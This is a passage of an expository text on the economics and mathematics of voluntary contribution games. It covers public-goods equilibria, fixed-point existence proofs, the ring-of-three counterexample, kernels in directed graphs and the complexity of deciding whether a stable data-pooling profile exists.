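Economists' standard model of voluntary giving is smooth and has no requirements. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) considers people who divide their wealth between private consumption and gifts to a public good, such as a park. Person i has wealth wi, gives gi and keeps xi = wi − gi. Person i's utility depends on xi and on the total G of everybody's gifts.

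Let G−i be the total that the others give. Adding it to both sides of person i's budget gives xi + G = wi + G−i, so each person chooses as if they had an income of wi + G−i to divide between private consumption and the public good. Cornes and Hartley (2003) call this sum full income in *Aggregative Public Good Games*. The only restriction is that G cannot be less than G−i, because nobody can take back what others have given.

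Let ζi(·) be the amount of the public good that person i would choose at a given full income. As Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, set out the model, the total that person i wants is max{ζi(wi + G−i), G−i}. Its best response is therefore

gi = max{ζi(wi + G−i) − G−i, 0}.

Models usually assume that people want more of both private consumption and the public good as they grow richer. When others give one pound more, a giver's full income rises by a pound. The giver spends only part of that on private consumption, so they cut their own gift by less than a pound. A neighbour who only wants the footbridge to reach its total would cut their gift by the full pound.

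Suppose two people each have wealth 2 and spend half of any full income on the public good. Person 1's best response is (2 + g2)/2 − g2 = 1 − g2/2, or zero if that is negative. This is the same as hospital 1's best response, and the equilibrium is again (2/3, 2/3). But the games differ in how the other player's contribution affects a player's benefit. When the other hospital's contribution rises from 0 to 1, hospital 1's benefit stays at 1 because it uses all the help to cut its own contribution of records. When the other person's gift rises from 0 to 1, the park person 1 enjoys grows from 1 to 1.5.

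Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that, under weak assumptions, their contribution game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Two readers later argued that the proof was wrong, though the theorem was right. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1992) replied in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods* with a clearer proof, and said they preferred to call the old one "unduly opaque rather than wrong".

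Cornes and Hartley have a shorter argument. For each possible total, they find the gift each person would be content with if that were the total. In the example, a person content with a total of Q consumes Q privately, so they give 2 − Q. The two gifts add up to 4 − 2Q, which falls as Q rises, so it equals Q only at Q = 4/3. The footbridge has no unique answer. Once the total is 12, each neighbour is content with any share up to 5, so the total does not determine who pays what.

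The model's best-known result is that redistributing wealth can leave total giving unchanged. If person 2 hands 0.2 of its wealth to person 1, person 1's gift becomes 2.2 − Q and person 2's becomes 1.8 − Q. The sum is still 4 − 2Q, so the total stays at 4/3. Person 1 gives 0.2 more, person 2 gives 0.2 less, and both consume what they did before. Faias and colleagues credit this neutrality result to Warr (1983) and note that it holds only among people who give both before and after the transfer. If person 2 hands over a whole unit, it stops giving. Person 1, with wealth 3, gives 1.5 alone, and the total rises.

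If a player has a hard requirement that it can afford, its best response does not depend on its wealth, so even a large transfer changes nothing. Smooth givers come close to this when there are many of them. Cornes and Hartley calculate that if ten identical givers each spend half of any extra full income on the public good, one more pound of income among them raises the total by only one eleventh of a pound. With a hundred givers, the total rises by 1/101 of a pound. In the ten-giver case, an outsider who paid a pound directly into the park fund would also raise the total by one eleventh of a pound, because the givers would cut their own contributions by ten-elevenths of a pound.

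A threshold can also become smooth if nobody knows exactly where it lies. If the neighbours are unsure how much the footbridge will cost, each extra pound raises the chance of getting it, so they can weigh that gain against the pound even though the bridge is all-or-nothing. Barbieri and Malueg's *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* uses this connection to apply techniques from games with uncertain thresholds to the model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian. The match requires best responses that are linear in the others' contributions, as 1 − g2/2 is until it reaches zero.

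## Existence when contributions can be divided finely

Blum and colleagues prove that a stable profile exists when players can contribute any fraction of a unit, every player is self-sufficient, and benefits rise fast enough with a player's own contribution and not too fast with anyone else's. The stable profiles are the fixed points of the best-response map, so the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that the map has one.

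### Brouwer's theorem

Brouwer proved that a continuous map from a compact, convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. A map is continuous if small enough changes in the input make only small changes in the output. A set in ordinary k-dimensional space is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges, and convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

In one dimension the proof is short. Let g be a continuous map from the interval [0, 1] to itself. Then g(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it equals 0 somewhere in the interval, and there g(x) = x. This is enough for the two hospitals, because hospital 1's response to hospital 2's response is ½ + θ1/4, which is a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself. With three or more players, the problem generally cannot be reduced to one number, so the proof needs the full theorem.

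None of the assumptions can be dropped. Adding 1 to every number is continuous but has no fixed point, because the number line is unbounded. Moving every number halfway towards 1 has no fixed point among the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, because only 1 itself would stay in place. Turning a metal washer by a quarter turn moves every point of it, because the centre, the only point that would stay still, is in the hole. On the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive, a map that sends every number below ½ to 1 and all the others to 0 has no fixed point because it jumps. Such jumps are the main obstacle to a fixed point in contribution games.

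### The theorem and its proof

Let the box be the set of profiles in which each player i contributes between 0 and ϑi, the amount with which it could meet its requirement alone. Blum and colleagues call the benefits well-behaved if each player i has constants c1 ≥ 0 and c2 > 0 such that, everywhere in the box,

- its own contribution raises its benefit at a rate of at least c2, that is, ∂ui/∂θi ≥ c2;
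- any other player's contribution raises its benefit at a rate between 0 and c1, that is, 0 ≤ ∂ui/∂θj ≤ c1 for every j ≠ i.

For the two hospitals, c1 = ½ and c2 = 1. The theorem guarantees a stable profile whenever every player is self-sufficient and the benefits are well-behaved.

The proof starts from the fact that no best response exceeds ϑi, so the best-response map sends the compact, convex box into itself.

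Next comes continuity. Suppose that the others' contributions change from θ−i to θ′−i, and let d be the sum of the sizes of these changes. Let x be player i's best response before the change and x′ its best response after it. Now imagine that player i contributes x′ but the others go back to their old contributions. Its benefit falls by at most c1d. If it adds (c1/c2)d to its own contribution, its benefit rises by at least c1d, which makes up the loss. So x′ + (c1/c2)d is sufficient under the old contributions, and

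x ≤ x′ + (c1/c2)d.

The same argument with the two situations swapped gives x′ ≤ x + (c1/c2)d. The best response therefore changes by at most c1/c2 times the total change in the others' contributions, so it cannot jump. For the hospitals, c1/c2 is ½, and their responses fall at exactly this rate.

The published proof has a small gap here. The amount x′ + (c1/c2)d may exceed ϑi, and extra contributions are not guaranteed to raise the benefit at rate c2 outside the box. Capping this amount at ϑi closes the gap. If x′ + (c1/c2)d exceeds ϑi, then x is already below x′ + (c1/c2)d, because no best response exceeds ϑi.

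The map is now continuous from the box to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. This holds whatever the size of c1/c2. With a ratio of 1,000, players would react very strongly to each other, but a stable profile would still exist. The theorem does not establish how many stable profiles there are or whether players who keep adjusting would ever reach one.

### Linear benefits and random coverage

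Linear benefits satisfy the condition. If ui(θ) = Σj Wijθj with Wii = 1, then c2 = 1 and c1 is the largest weight that player i gives to any other player. The best response, max(0, μi − Σj≠i Wijθj), is continuous. The condition also holds for any positive Wii, so every linear game with positive own weights and no negative weights has a stable profile.

Random coverage, in which a model is right about every type of case that someone has sampled and guesses on the rest, takes more care. The formula for its accuracy applies to whole numbers of records. Blum and colleagues interpret a fractional contribution as a lottery between the two nearest whole numbers, so a player who contributes 2.3 draws two records with probability 0.7 and three with probability 0.3. Between whole numbers, a player's accuracy then changes along a straight line as any one contribution changes. The slope is the gain from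 one more record. When everyone has drawn a whole number of records, a further record from player j raises player i's accuracy by

½ Σx qix qjx Πl (1 − qlx)^θl.

Each term is the product of the frequency of type x among player i's cases, the chance that the new record is of type x, and the chance that nobody has drawn type x before.

Every factor in the product is at most 1, so the gain is largest when nobody has drawn anything. It then equals ½ Σx qix qjx, which is at most ½, so c1 = ½ always works. A player gains least from their own records when everybody already contributes the amount they would need alone. The gain is still positive there as long as some type that matters to the player might be missing, and Blum and colleagues show that this holds when all requirements are below 1 by some margin. The derivative does not exist at whole numbers, where the slope changes abruptly, but the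 proof only needs the slopes on both sides to stay within the bounds, and they do.

In the earlier example of two players with two equally common types of case and a requirement of 3/4, both players have the benefit 1 − ½(1 − θ1/2)(1 − θ2/2) for contributions up to 1. Player 1's own contribution raises its benefit at a rate of ¼(1 − θ2/2), which is never below 1/8, and player 2's raises it at a rate of at most ¼, so the ratio c1/c2 is 2. Player 1's best response is (2 − 2θ2)/(2 − θ2), which falls from 1 to 0 as θ2 goes from 0 to 1, at a rate that rises from ½ to 2. A response can therefore change as fast as the proof allows. The game has stable profiles at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third in which both players contribute about 0.59.

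### The ring with divisible contributions

The ring of three shows what can happen when a player's own contribution stops mattering. Suppose that its players may contribute any amount between 0 and 1, where θi is the probability that player i draws its single record. Player i has to guess only if neither it nor the player before it draws one, so

ui(θ) = 1 − ½(1 − θi)(1 − θi−1).

Player i's benefit rises with its own contribution at a rate of ½(1 − θi−1). This rate is zero when player i−1 contributes a full unit, because player i then already knows the answer.

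With a requirement of 1, player i must be certain of the answer, so either θi or θi−1 must equal 1. Player i's best response is therefore 1 if the player before it contributes less than 1, and 0 if that player contributes 1. For example, when the previous player's contribution rises from 0.999 to 1, the best response drops from 1 to 0. At a fixed point, every contribution would have to be 0 or 1, and each player would have to do the opposite of the player before it. Player 2 would then do the opposite of player 1, and player 3 the same as player 1. Player 1, who comes after player 3, would have to do the opposite of itself, so there is no stable profile.

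With a requirement of 0.98, there is exactly one fixed point. Let yi = 1 − θi be the chance that player i draws nothing. The requirement becomes yi yi−1 ≤ 0.04. A player on its own would have to contribute 0.96, so every y in the box is at least 0.04. If the product is below 0.04, a player can therefore cut its contribution until the product is exactly 0.04. At a fixed point, then, y1y3, y2y1 and y3y2 all equal 0.04. So y1, y2 and y3 are all 0.2, and every player contributes 0.8.

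For any requirement μ between ½ and 1, the same calculation gives contributions of 1 − √(2(1 − μ)) each.

| Requirement | Amount needed alone | Limit on the response's slope (c1/c2) | Stable contribution of each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.64 | about 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 25 | 0.8 |
| 0.995 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | none | no stable profile |

As the requirement approaches 1, the stable profile approaches (1, 1, 1), where any player could cut their contribution to zero. Few real accuracy targets demand certainty, as the last row does, but the rows above it already pose practical problems. With a requirement of 0.995, a player can contribute nothing if their predecessor contributes 0.99, but must contribute 0.5 if the predecessor contributes 0.98. A stable profile exists, but players would need to know each other's contributions very precisely to find it, and a later section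 shows that repeated best responses do not converge to it.

### How much of this the proof needs

The limits on the two rates are sufficient for a fixed point to exist, but not necessary. Suppose two players each need θi + √θj ≥ 1. A contribution of 0.01 from the other player lowers a player's best response from 1 to 0.9. The other player's contribution raises the benefit at a rate of 1/(2√θj), which grows without limit as θj approaches zero, so no c1 exists. Yet the best response, 1 − √θj, is continuous, and there is a fixed point where both players contribute about 0.382, because √0.382 is about 0.618.

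A stable profile may not exist, however, if others' contributions can make a participant's benefit jump. Suppose three hospitals are arranged in a ring, and each needs either a full unit of its own records or any records at all from the hospital before it, perhaps because a regulator accepts a smaller study once it includes an outside site. Each hospital's best response is to contribute 0 if the one before it contributes anything and 1 otherwise. As in the ring with a requirement of 1, a stable profile would require each hospital to do the opposite of the one before it, which three hospitals in a ring cannot all do.

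Two simpler conditions cover both the square roots and the earlier examples. If each benefit is continuous in the whole profile, and a player's own contribution always raises its benefit, however slowly, then the best-response map is continuous. To see why, suppose that a sequence of profiles approaches θ while player i's best responses approach some amount z. By continuity, z is sufficient at θ. If a smaller amount were also sufficient at θ, then an amount slightly below z would give the player strictly more than it requires. That amount would still be sufficient at profiles close to θ, so the best responses there could not approach z. Hence z is the best response at θ.

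Even this condition is stronger than necessary. Suppose that the hospitals' accuracy cannot rise above 1, so u1 = min(1, θ1 + θ2/2), and that they require 0.9. At (1, 1) extra records do not improve accuracy, but this flat stretch lies above the requirement and never affects a best response. A flat stretch is a problem only where a small drop in others' contributions takes it below the requirement, as in the ring.

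### Players who need help

Without self-sufficiency, a player may have no best response. Suppose each of the two hospitals has only 0.7 units of records but would need 1 to meet its requirement alone. If the other contributes less than 0.6, a hospital cannot meet its requirement even by contributing all its records, so the best-response map is undefined there. The profile (2/3, 2/3) is still stable, because each hospital has enough records to contribute 2/3, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a stable profile exists.

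One could complete the map by having a hospital that cannot meet its requirement contribute everything it has. The completed map is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem applies, but a fixed point may no longer meet every player's requirement. If the hospitals have 0.6 units each, the fixed point is (0.6, 0.6), where each gets a benefit of only 0.9.

In that case no profile would satisfy both hospitals. But there may be no stable profile even when both could be satisfied. Suppose hospital 1 requires a benefit of only 0.2, while hospital 2 still requires 1 and has 0.7 units. The profile (0.6, 0.7) is feasible, but hospital 1 never has reason to contribute more than 0.2, which would leave hospital 2 with a benefit of at most 0.8. A hospital that depends on others can meet its requirement only if the others' own requirements lead them to contribute enough.

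The proof also assumes that others' contributions never hurt, which keeps the responses inside the box. Without this assumption, a stable outcome may not exist. For example, if two people each have to speak one unit louder than the other, no pair of volumes is stable.

### Several best responses at once

Brouwer's theorem does not cover best responses in Nash's games, because a player may have several equally good replies to the same profile. Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem in 1941 to maps that assign a set to each point, and Nash used this extension in his 1950 note. Suppose a map assigns to each point of a compact, convex set a non-empty, convex subset of that set. Suppose also that whenever points xₙ converge to x, and points yₙ in the subsets assigned to them converge to y, y is in the subset assigned to x. Then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it.

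The convexity condition in Kakutani's theorem often fails. If contributing 0 and contributing 1 are equally good but everything in between is worse, the set of best responses has a gap. Filling the gap makes the theorem apply, but the fixed point may then include a contribution that no player would choose. In the divisible ring with a requirement of 1, the response jumps when the previous player's contribution reaches 1. If we count every amount between 0 and 1 as a response at that point, (1, 1, 1) becomes a fixed point. The stable profiles approached this profile as the requirement rose, but it is not itself stable.

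Filling the gaps between equally good options makes more sense in a large population, where some players can choose one option and the rest another. In *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning* (2026), each client picks a privacy setting from a finite menu, and its best choice depends on the average setting across all clients. The existence proof fills the gaps between equally good settings, averages over the clients and applies Kakutani's theorem to find an average that the clients' best responses reproduce. With few clients, there may be no actual choices that produce this average. Suppose three clients choose between a high and a low setting, and each prefers the high one when the average is below the midpoint and the low one when it is above. The fixed point is the midpoint, but three clients who each choose high or low cannot average to it.

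### When the best response jumps

Jumps in the best response are common when data has no value until there is enough of it. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, give the example of a self-driving system that is worth nothing until it is accurate enough to pass a safety test. In their game, a participant's payoff is the accuracy of the model it receives minus a cost ci for each record. While accuracy is zero, extra records only add to the cost, but after that the payoff may rise to a peak. The best response is therefore to contribute either nothing or the amount at the peak, and a slight change in the others' contributions can switch it from one to the other. In one of their illustrations, it jumps from 0 to more than 125 records.

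The existence proof bounds contributions without assuming self-sufficiency, because accuracy is at most 1 and so nobody gains by contributing more than 1/ci. To deal with the jumps, the proof starts with nobody contributing and forms a group of the participants who would rather contribute something. It then applies Kakutani's theorem to this group, holding everyone else at zero. If an outsider wants to join at the resulting fixed point, the group expands and the argument repeats, which can happen at most once per participant.

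This reasoning assumes that participants who join will not want to leave when others join or change their contributions. Without that assumption, the theorem can fail. Suppose a model has zero accuracy until it has half a unit of data, after which its accuracy rises steadily to 1 at one unit. Participant 2 pays 0.5 per unit and gets a model trained on everyone's data. Participant 1 pays 1.2 per unit and gets a model in which participant 2's data counts a third as much as participant 1's own.

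Alone, participant 1 would bear a cost of 1.2 for an accuracy worth 1, so it stays out unless participant 2 contributes at least half a unit. If participant 1 joins, it contributes 1 minus a third of participant 2's contribution, which is at least 2/3. Participant 2's best response is then at most a third of a unit, so participant 1 would rather leave. But if participant 1 contributes nothing, participant 2 contributes a full unit, and participant 1 would rather join. The game therefore has no pure-strategy equilibrium, although it meets the theorem's stated conditions.

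Karimireddy and colleagues later recommend a rule that avoids this problem. It rewards extra contributions with a more accurate model, and they show that a participant's best response under it never falls when the others contribute more.

### Other routes to existence

Work on data pooling in 2025 and 2026 mostly gives participants payoffs instead of requirements, and does not seem to have weakened Blum and colleagues' conditions for games with requirements. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It borrows the conditions for a game in which each participant chooses an effort between 0 and 1, but allows the rate at which a participant's own effort raises its payoff to be zero. In a game with payoffs, this makes existence trivial, because if more effort never lowers anyone's payoff, full effort by everyone is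 a Nash equilibrium. In a game with requirements, the relaxed condition is too weak to guarantee a stable profile, since the divisible ring satisfies it but has none when the requirement is 1.

Concavity, meaning diminishing returns along every straight line through the set of profiles, is a more useful substitute. In *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026) give participant i an accuracy of 1 − (Σj wijsj + 1)^(−β), where sj is participant j's contribution, wij is how useful its data is to participant i, and β, at most 1, sets how quickly returns diminish. Each participant pays a fixed cost per record and has a limited supply. They study payments that steer participants towards the best outcome for the group. Their existence result requires concave payoffs and bounded contributions, but no lower limit on any slope. When a payoff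 is concave, a participant's best contributions form an interval, as Kakutani's theorem requires.

If requirements replace payoffs, the accuracy formula reduces to the linear case, because accuracy is at least μ exactly when Σj wijsj ≥ (1 − μ)^(−1/β) − 1. For μ = 0.9, the weighted sum must be at least 9 if β = 1 and at least 99 if β = ½.

More generally, a game with requirements has a stable profile, whatever the slopes, if benefits are continuous and concave in the whole profile. Take two profiles of the others' contributions and player i's best response to each. At the midpoint between the profiles, the average of the two responses is still sufficient, so the best response there is at most that average. A function with this property on a box can jump only at the box's edge, and only upwards on reaching it. The best response cannot jump this way, because benefits are continuous and so a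 limit of sufficient amounts is sufficient. Best responses are therefore continuous, and a stable profile exists. The square-root example is concave in this sense. The divisible ring is not, although each player's benefit is linear in its own contribution. If two neighbours each need an accuracy of 0.98 from their combined efforts, a contribution of 0.96 from either one alone is enough, but 0.48 from each gives an accuracy of only about 0.86.

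Existence can also be proved without a fixed-point theorem. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) does this for a game in which competing organisations train a shared model and choose how much data to generate. Given the others' choices, each organisation's best choice is the one that minimises a function F, which is the same for all of them. Because F is continuous on a compact set, it reaches its minimum at some combination of choices. No organisation can do better there by changing only its own choice, so that combination is a Nash equilibrium.

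Some contribution games have such a function too. If benefits are linear, own weights are 1 and players help each other equally, so that Wij = Wji, take

F(θ) = ½ Σi Σj Wijθiθj − Σi μiθi.

With the others' contributions fixed, F is smallest when player i plays their best response, θi = max(0, μi − Σj≠i Wijθj). For the two hospitals, F is ½θ1² + ½θ2² + ½θ1θ2 − θ1 − θ2, which is smallest at (2/3, 2/3). The construction requires any two players to help each other equally, so it does not apply to the ring, where each player helps only the next one.

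## Whole-unit contributions and the ring of three

The existence theorem in the last section assumes that players can contribute any fraction of a unit. But some contributions come only in whole units, such as labelled hospital records or boilers in flats. With whole units, best responses jump, so Brouwer's theorem no longer applies. Some whole-unit games still have a stable profile, but the ring of three does not.

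Each player in the ring needs a unit from itself or from the player before it, so its best response is to contribute exactly when that player does not. One unit serves only two players, so a profile with fewer than two contributors leaves at least one player without the unit it needs. If two or three players contribute, one of them comes directly after another and can withdraw its unit. So none of the eight profiles is stable.

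If the players adjust one at a time, they go round in circles:

| Profile | Player who wants to change | Reason | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | player 1's unit is enough | cuts to 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 3 | nobody's unit helps it | contributes 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | player 3's unit is enough | cuts to 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | nobody's unit helps it | contributes 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 3 | player 2's unit is enough | cuts to 0 |
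| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | nobody's unit helps it | contributes 1 |

The last change leads back to (1, 1, 0). Only one player wants to change at each step, so the best-response map, which moves all players at once, produces the same loop. The map alternates forever between the two remaining profiles, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). If the players instead move one at a time from either of those profiles, the first change takes them into the loop.

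### Two theorems built on the ring

Blum and colleagues use the ring to prove that a data-pooling game can have no stable profile. They then extend it to players who may contribute any whole number of records. Each player's cases now fall into d equally common types, and a record from player i settles one type for player i and one for the next player. Player i's expected accuracy is

ui(θ) = 1 − ½(1 − 1/d)^(θi + θi−1).

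Player i and the player before it must together contribute at least m records. In a stable profile, every such pair contributes exactly m. If a pair contributed more, player i could drop a record, unless player i contributed nothing. In that case the player before it would be contributing more than m, which is more than it needs even alone, so that player could drop a record. The equations θ1 + θ3 = m, θ2 + θ1 = m and θ3 + θ2 = m then force all three contributions to equal m/2, so no stable profile in whole records exists if m is odd.

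For example, with two types of case and a requirement of 0.9, m is 3 and no profile is stable. If the requirement is 0.95, m is 4 and (2, 2, 2) is stable.

This failure matters less as m grows. If m is 99, the profile (50, 50, 49) meets every requirement, and only player 2 can cut, by a single record. Best responses would still cycle as before, but over one record in fifty, a difference few hospitals would act on. Non-existence is a serious problem when a single unit is a large part of what a player needs.

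Procaccia and colleagues prove the same result with a ring that needs no hidden coins, only patients who partly overlap. There are three types of case, and the players meet them with these probabilities:

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Player 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Each player wants a probability of at least 1/3 of getting a model that is wrong on at most a third of that player's cases. The labels of different types are unrelated, and the players assume the worst about any type that nobody has sampled. Player 1 therefore gets an accurate enough model exactly when the pooled data include type B. A record from player 1 is of type B with probability 2/3, and a record from player 2 with probability 1/3, so one record from either player is enough to meet player 1's requirement. Player 3 never samples type B, so its records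 do not help player 1.

The other two players are in the same position. Player 2 needs type C, which it can get from its own record or player 3's, but not from player 1's. Player 3 needs type A, which it can get from its own record or player 1's, but not from player 2's. Each player now depends on the next one, so this is the same ring in the opposite direction.

The example depends on the target being weak. If the players wanted a probability of 0.4, another player's single record would no longer be enough, and (1, 1, 1) would be stable. Blum and colleagues construct a case in which the problem also arises at high accuracy.

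### Kernels

The ring is one case of a more general game in which each player contributes one unit or nothing. A player's own unit is always enough for it, and so is a unit from any one of certain other players. A graph of the game has an arrow from each player to every other player whose unit is enough for it. In the original ring, the only arrow from each player goes to the player before it.

A player's best response is to contribute nothing if it points to a contributor, and one unit otherwise. A profile is therefore stable exactly when

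- no contributor points to another contributor, since it could then cut its unit;
- every player who contributes nothing points to a contributor.

Graph theorists call a set of points with these two properties a kernel. According to *More on discrete convexity* (2023), Charles Bouton used the idea in 1901 to analyse the game of Nim, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended it to arbitrary networks of arrows in 1944. In Nim, the kernel is the set of positions in which the player about to move will lose against good play. Every move from such a position leads out of the set, and from any other position some move leads into it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to solve games in which players form coalitions. Their points were possible outcomes, and an arrow meant that some coalition could replace one outcome with another that it preferred. Economists now call their solution a stable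 set.

Kernels also turn up in the study of paradoxes. *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* (2026) treats each point as a sentence saying that everything it points to is false. The sentences can be consistently labelled true or false exactly when there is a kernel, which is the set of true sentences. The ring of three corresponds to three sentences, each saying that the one before it is false. If the first is true, the second is false, so the third is true, which makes the first false.

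### Richardson's theorem

The same argument shows that a ring with any odd number of players has no stable profile. A ring with an even number has two, because the players can alternate in two ways. Moses Richardson proved more generally that a finite network has a kernel if it has no directed cycle of odd length, meaning no route that follows the arrows back to its start in an odd number of steps. *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) dates this result to 1946.

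In terms of the game, the proof starts with a smallest closed group of players, where a group is closed if nobody in it points to anyone outside it. If the group has one player, that player can rely on nobody and must contribute. Otherwise, every member can reach every other by following arrows, because the players that any member can reach form a closed group.

We can divide the group into two camps by whether it takes an even or an odd number of steps to reach each player from a chosen member. If some player could be reached both ways, adding the same route back to the start would make one of the two round trips odd, and any odd round trip contains an odd cycle, which this group does not have. So the camps do not overlap, and every arrow runs from one camp to the other. If one camp contributes and the other rests, no contributor points to another contributor, and every resting player points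 to a contributor.

We then remove this group and everyone else who points to one of its contributors, since those others need contribute nothing. We repeat the procedure with the remaining players until none are left. Later choices don't affect earlier ones, because nobody in a closed group points to a player who remains.

If the network has no cycles, every closed group found this way is a single player and there is never a choice to make, so the stable profile is unique.

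A stable profile can exist despite an odd cycle. Suppose a fourth player, whom nobody can help, joins the ring of three, and its unit is enough for player 1. The newcomer contributes, so player 1 rests, player 2 contributes and player 3 rests, and nobody wants to change. Several later theorems allow odd cycles that have enough shortcuts. *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs* (2025) presents a theorem by Galeana-Sánchez and Neumann-Lara that requires every odd cycle to have at least two shortcuts leading to consecutive points on it, and then relaxes that condition.

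The theorem can fail with infinitely many players. An endless queue in which a unit from anyone further back is enough for a player has no stable profile, even though it has no cycle. If some player contributed in a stable profile, everybody behind it would have to rest, but then the player just behind it would have nobody to rely on. If nobody contributed, everybody would fall short.

### Mutual links

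In many networks help runs both ways, as when two neighbours can each use the other's tools. Such networks always have a stable profile, whatever cycles they contain. We can find one by going through the players in any order and having each contribute unless a player linked to them already does. At the end, no two contributors are linked, and everyone else is linked to a contributor.

The contributors form a maximal independent set, meaning that no two of them are linked and every other player is linked to at least one of them. Do Dinh and Hollender (2024), in *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games*, credit Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) with showing that the stable profiles of a network with mutual links are exactly these sets. In the ring of three, the same procedure fails at the last step. Player 1 contributes, player 2 rests, and player 3 contributes, but player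 3's unit is also enough for player 1, who now wants to cut their own contribution.

Mutual help also guarantees a stable profile when players may contribute several whole units, provided that benefits are linear, own weights are 1 and any two players help each other equally. The function F from the last section needs only a small change:

G(θ) = ½ Σi Σj Wijθiθj − Σi (μi + ½)θi.

If player i contributes x and would need bi = μi − Σj≠i Wijθj to meet its requirement exactly, adding one unit changes G by x − bi. So G falls when a player that is short adds a unit. When a player drops a unit it does not need, G falls or stays the same. Among the profiles in which nobody contributes more than it would need alone, take one with the lowest G, breaking ties by lowest total contribution. In that profile nobody is short and nobody can drop a unit without falling short, so it is stable.

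### Deciding whether a stable profile exists

It is easy to check whether a given profile is stable, but it can be hard to find out whether a directed network has a stable profile. Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, prove that the second problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution can be checked fast, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving all the others. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think that none exists. Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing*, also credit the result to Chvátal (1973), who proved it for kernels.

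The proof by Papadimitriou and Peng turns a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring that at least one of three statements about the variables holds. For each variable, the network has two players who can help each other, so exactly one of them contributes, and which one contributes determines whether the variable is true. A chain of players copies this choice to each place where the puzzle uses the variable.

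Each clause has its own ring of three, which has no stable profile by itself. One outside player can stabilize the ring, as the newcomer did above, but the network is built so that this player contributes only if one of the clause's three statements is true. The whole network therefore has a stable profile exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The result holds even if no player has more than three links in either direction. But it concerns the worst case as networks grow, and with a dozen players there are only 4,096 profiles to check. Papadimitriou and Peng also give fast methods for networks that are close to being trees.

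The paper also considers games in which a player may gain from more than one contribution, and its benefit depends only on how many it has access to. Deciding whether a stable outcome exists is easy for three kinds of benefit. If a first contribution is not worth its cost, it is stable for nobody to contribute. If every additional contribution is worth its cost, it is stable for everybody to contribute. In the third kind, a player wants to contribute exactly when an even number of the players who could help it contribute, so a stable outcome is a solution to a system of linear equations modulo 2. The problem is NP-complete for every other kind of benefit.

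### When a contributor can help only a few others

Deligkas and colleagues study contributors who can share with only k of the players they could help, and who choose which ones. For example, a driver has a limited number of free seats, and a streaming service may limit how many people can use one account.

When each contributor can help only one other player (k = 1), deciding whether a stable outcome exists is still NP-complete in general. There is a fast method if every player can reach every other by following arrows, but the method no longer works once a contributor can help two or more players. With k = 1, a stable outcome always exists if the network has no cycles, or if the players can be divided into two groups with every arrow running between the groups.

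Limits on sharing can even create a stable outcome. Suppose there are two rings of three, and player 1 of each ring can also help player 1 of the other. If a contribution helps everyone it can reach, no profile is stable. If either player 1 contributed, player 2 in the same ring would not need to, so player 3 would contribute and player 1 could stop. Therefore neither player 1 can contribute in a stable profile. But then player 2 in each ring must contribute and player 3 need not, so each player 1 gets no help and has a reason to contribute.

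Now suppose that each contributor can help only one other player. Player 1 of the first ring contributes and helps player 1 of the second. In both rings, player 2 contributes and helps player 3. Every player meets its requirement, and no contributor receives help, so none of them can cut its contribution. The outcome survives because player 1 of the first ring helps the other ring instead of its own player 2.

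### When only the total matters

A stable profile always exists if everyone benefits from the same total, no matter who supplied it. Suppose player i needs the total contribution to reach Ti. The profile is stable if the player with the highest requirement contributes that full amount and everyone else contributes nothing. That player would fall short by contributing less, and the others already meet their requirements and have nothing to cut. This holds for both whole-unit and fractional contributions.

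Stable contributions can be very unequal. If three hospitals with interchangeable records need totals of 900, 950 and 1,000, the third hospital contributes all 1,000 records. This is the only stable profile, because the total must be 1,000 and either of the other two could withdraw any record it contributed and still meet its need. If two hospitals both needed 1,000, they could split the total in any way.

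Economists have proved that equilibria exist in a much wider class of games, in which each player's best response falls as the others' total contribution rises, though not necessarily one for one. Novshek gave the original argument in 1985. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* calls the construction beautiful but doubts whether it amounted to a proof. Kukushkin (1994), in *A fixed-point theorem for decreasing mappings*, gave a rigorous version that also covers whole-unit contributions. Jensen (2010), in *Aggregative games and best-reply potentials*, extended the approach to other ways of combining the players' choices into one number, such as a weighted sum of their mean and variance. All of these results allow best responses to jump.

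The ring falls outside these theorems because each player responds to one particular neighbour. Kukushkin (2015), in *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, shows that a small change is enough for existence to fail. Three players contribute to three separate resources and respond to the list of all three totals. Each player's response still falls when the totals rise, but each player cares about a different resource, which produces the ring of three.

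A total also makes a stable profile easier to find. In *Search for a fixed point discrete operator*, Bashlaeva and Lebedev present a fast algorithm for finding fixed points of decreasing maps and apply it to the voluntary funding of public goods.

### Do mixed strategies rescue the ring?

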